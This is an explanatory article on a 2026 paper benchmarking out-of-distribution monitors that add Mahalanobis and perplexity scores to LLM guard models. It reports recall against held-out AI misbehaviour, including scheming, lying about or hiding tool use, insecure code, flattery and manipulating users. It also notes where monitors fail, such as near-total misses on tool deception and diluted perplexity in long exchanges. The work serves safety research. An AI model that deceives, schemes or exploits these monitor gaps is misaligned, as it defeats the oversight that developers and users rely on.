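Companies that run chatbots often add a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. It may miss kinds of misbehaviour that its training data did not include. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OOD detectors can catch some of the misbehaviour that guard models miss. Its benchmark, MOOD, is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

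Commercial guard models have already seen most known kinds of misbehaviour, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds. They then combined the guard's score with one or two OOD scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

One OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's last-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts each token. The weight $\lambda$ is set to the largest value that doesn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations the system catches, so choosing it requires no OOD examples.

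This system combines distance with a classifier's output, but the output measures how unsafe a conversation is, not how confident the classifier is. A conversation that the guard confidently classifies as safe gets a low score and isn't flagged. The goal also differs from that of out-of-distribution detection, since the system should flag unsafe conversations but not harmless ones, even if the harmless ones are unfamiliar.

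Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall (the share of unsafe conversations that a guard flags) for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
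| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

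Feng and colleagues' main result is that average recall rises from 39% to 45%. These averages include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard alone already catches 91%. Without that set, recall rises from 31% to 39%, so the gain on unseen misbehaviour is slightly larger but starts from a lower level.

The gain also depends on the threshold. If the system may flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding both OOD scores raises the published average from 33.7% to 35.5%. If it may flag 2%, the average rises from 44.1% to 50.2%.

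All the systems missed nearly every case of insecure code and deception about tools. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few unusual words in a long exchange barely change it. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on these sets, perhaps because the guard's activations for them lie off the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations vary. A group of five guards was no better than one (37.1%), because all five made much the same mistakes.

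Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard with OOD detection can match one 20 times larger without it, which was true in one of the two model families they tested. With both OOD scores, a guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. In the Gemma family, the smallest guard with both scores reached 34.8%, while the largest guard alone reached 40.4%. Adding Mahalanobis distance helped all six guards, by 2.6 to 7.6 points.

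Unfamiliar but harmless conversations cause false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the guard's training data did not include. The guard alone flagged none of them. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, and with Mahalanobis distance 98.4%. Mahalanobis distance was right to treat these conversations as OOD, but a monitor should have let them through because they were safe. If 200 of 10,000 safe conversations were in Swahili, the guard with Mahalanobis distance would wrongly flag about 197 of them, along with about 98 of the 9,800 familiar conversations.

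When Feng and colleagues added just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis score, the false alarms fell to 7.6% and the average recall stayed at 44.8%. A developer can make this correction only after noticing which harmless conversations the monitor flags, and would have to repeat it for other unfamiliar kinds.

Broader training helped more than the OOD scores did. For each kind of misbehaviour, Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data plus the other six kinds. Without an OOD detector, these guards averaged 52% recall on the kind left out, compared with 39% for the original guard with both OOD scores. Some of this gain came from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools. The gain was also uneven, with recall rising from 37% to 82% on scheming but reaching only 2% on insecure code.
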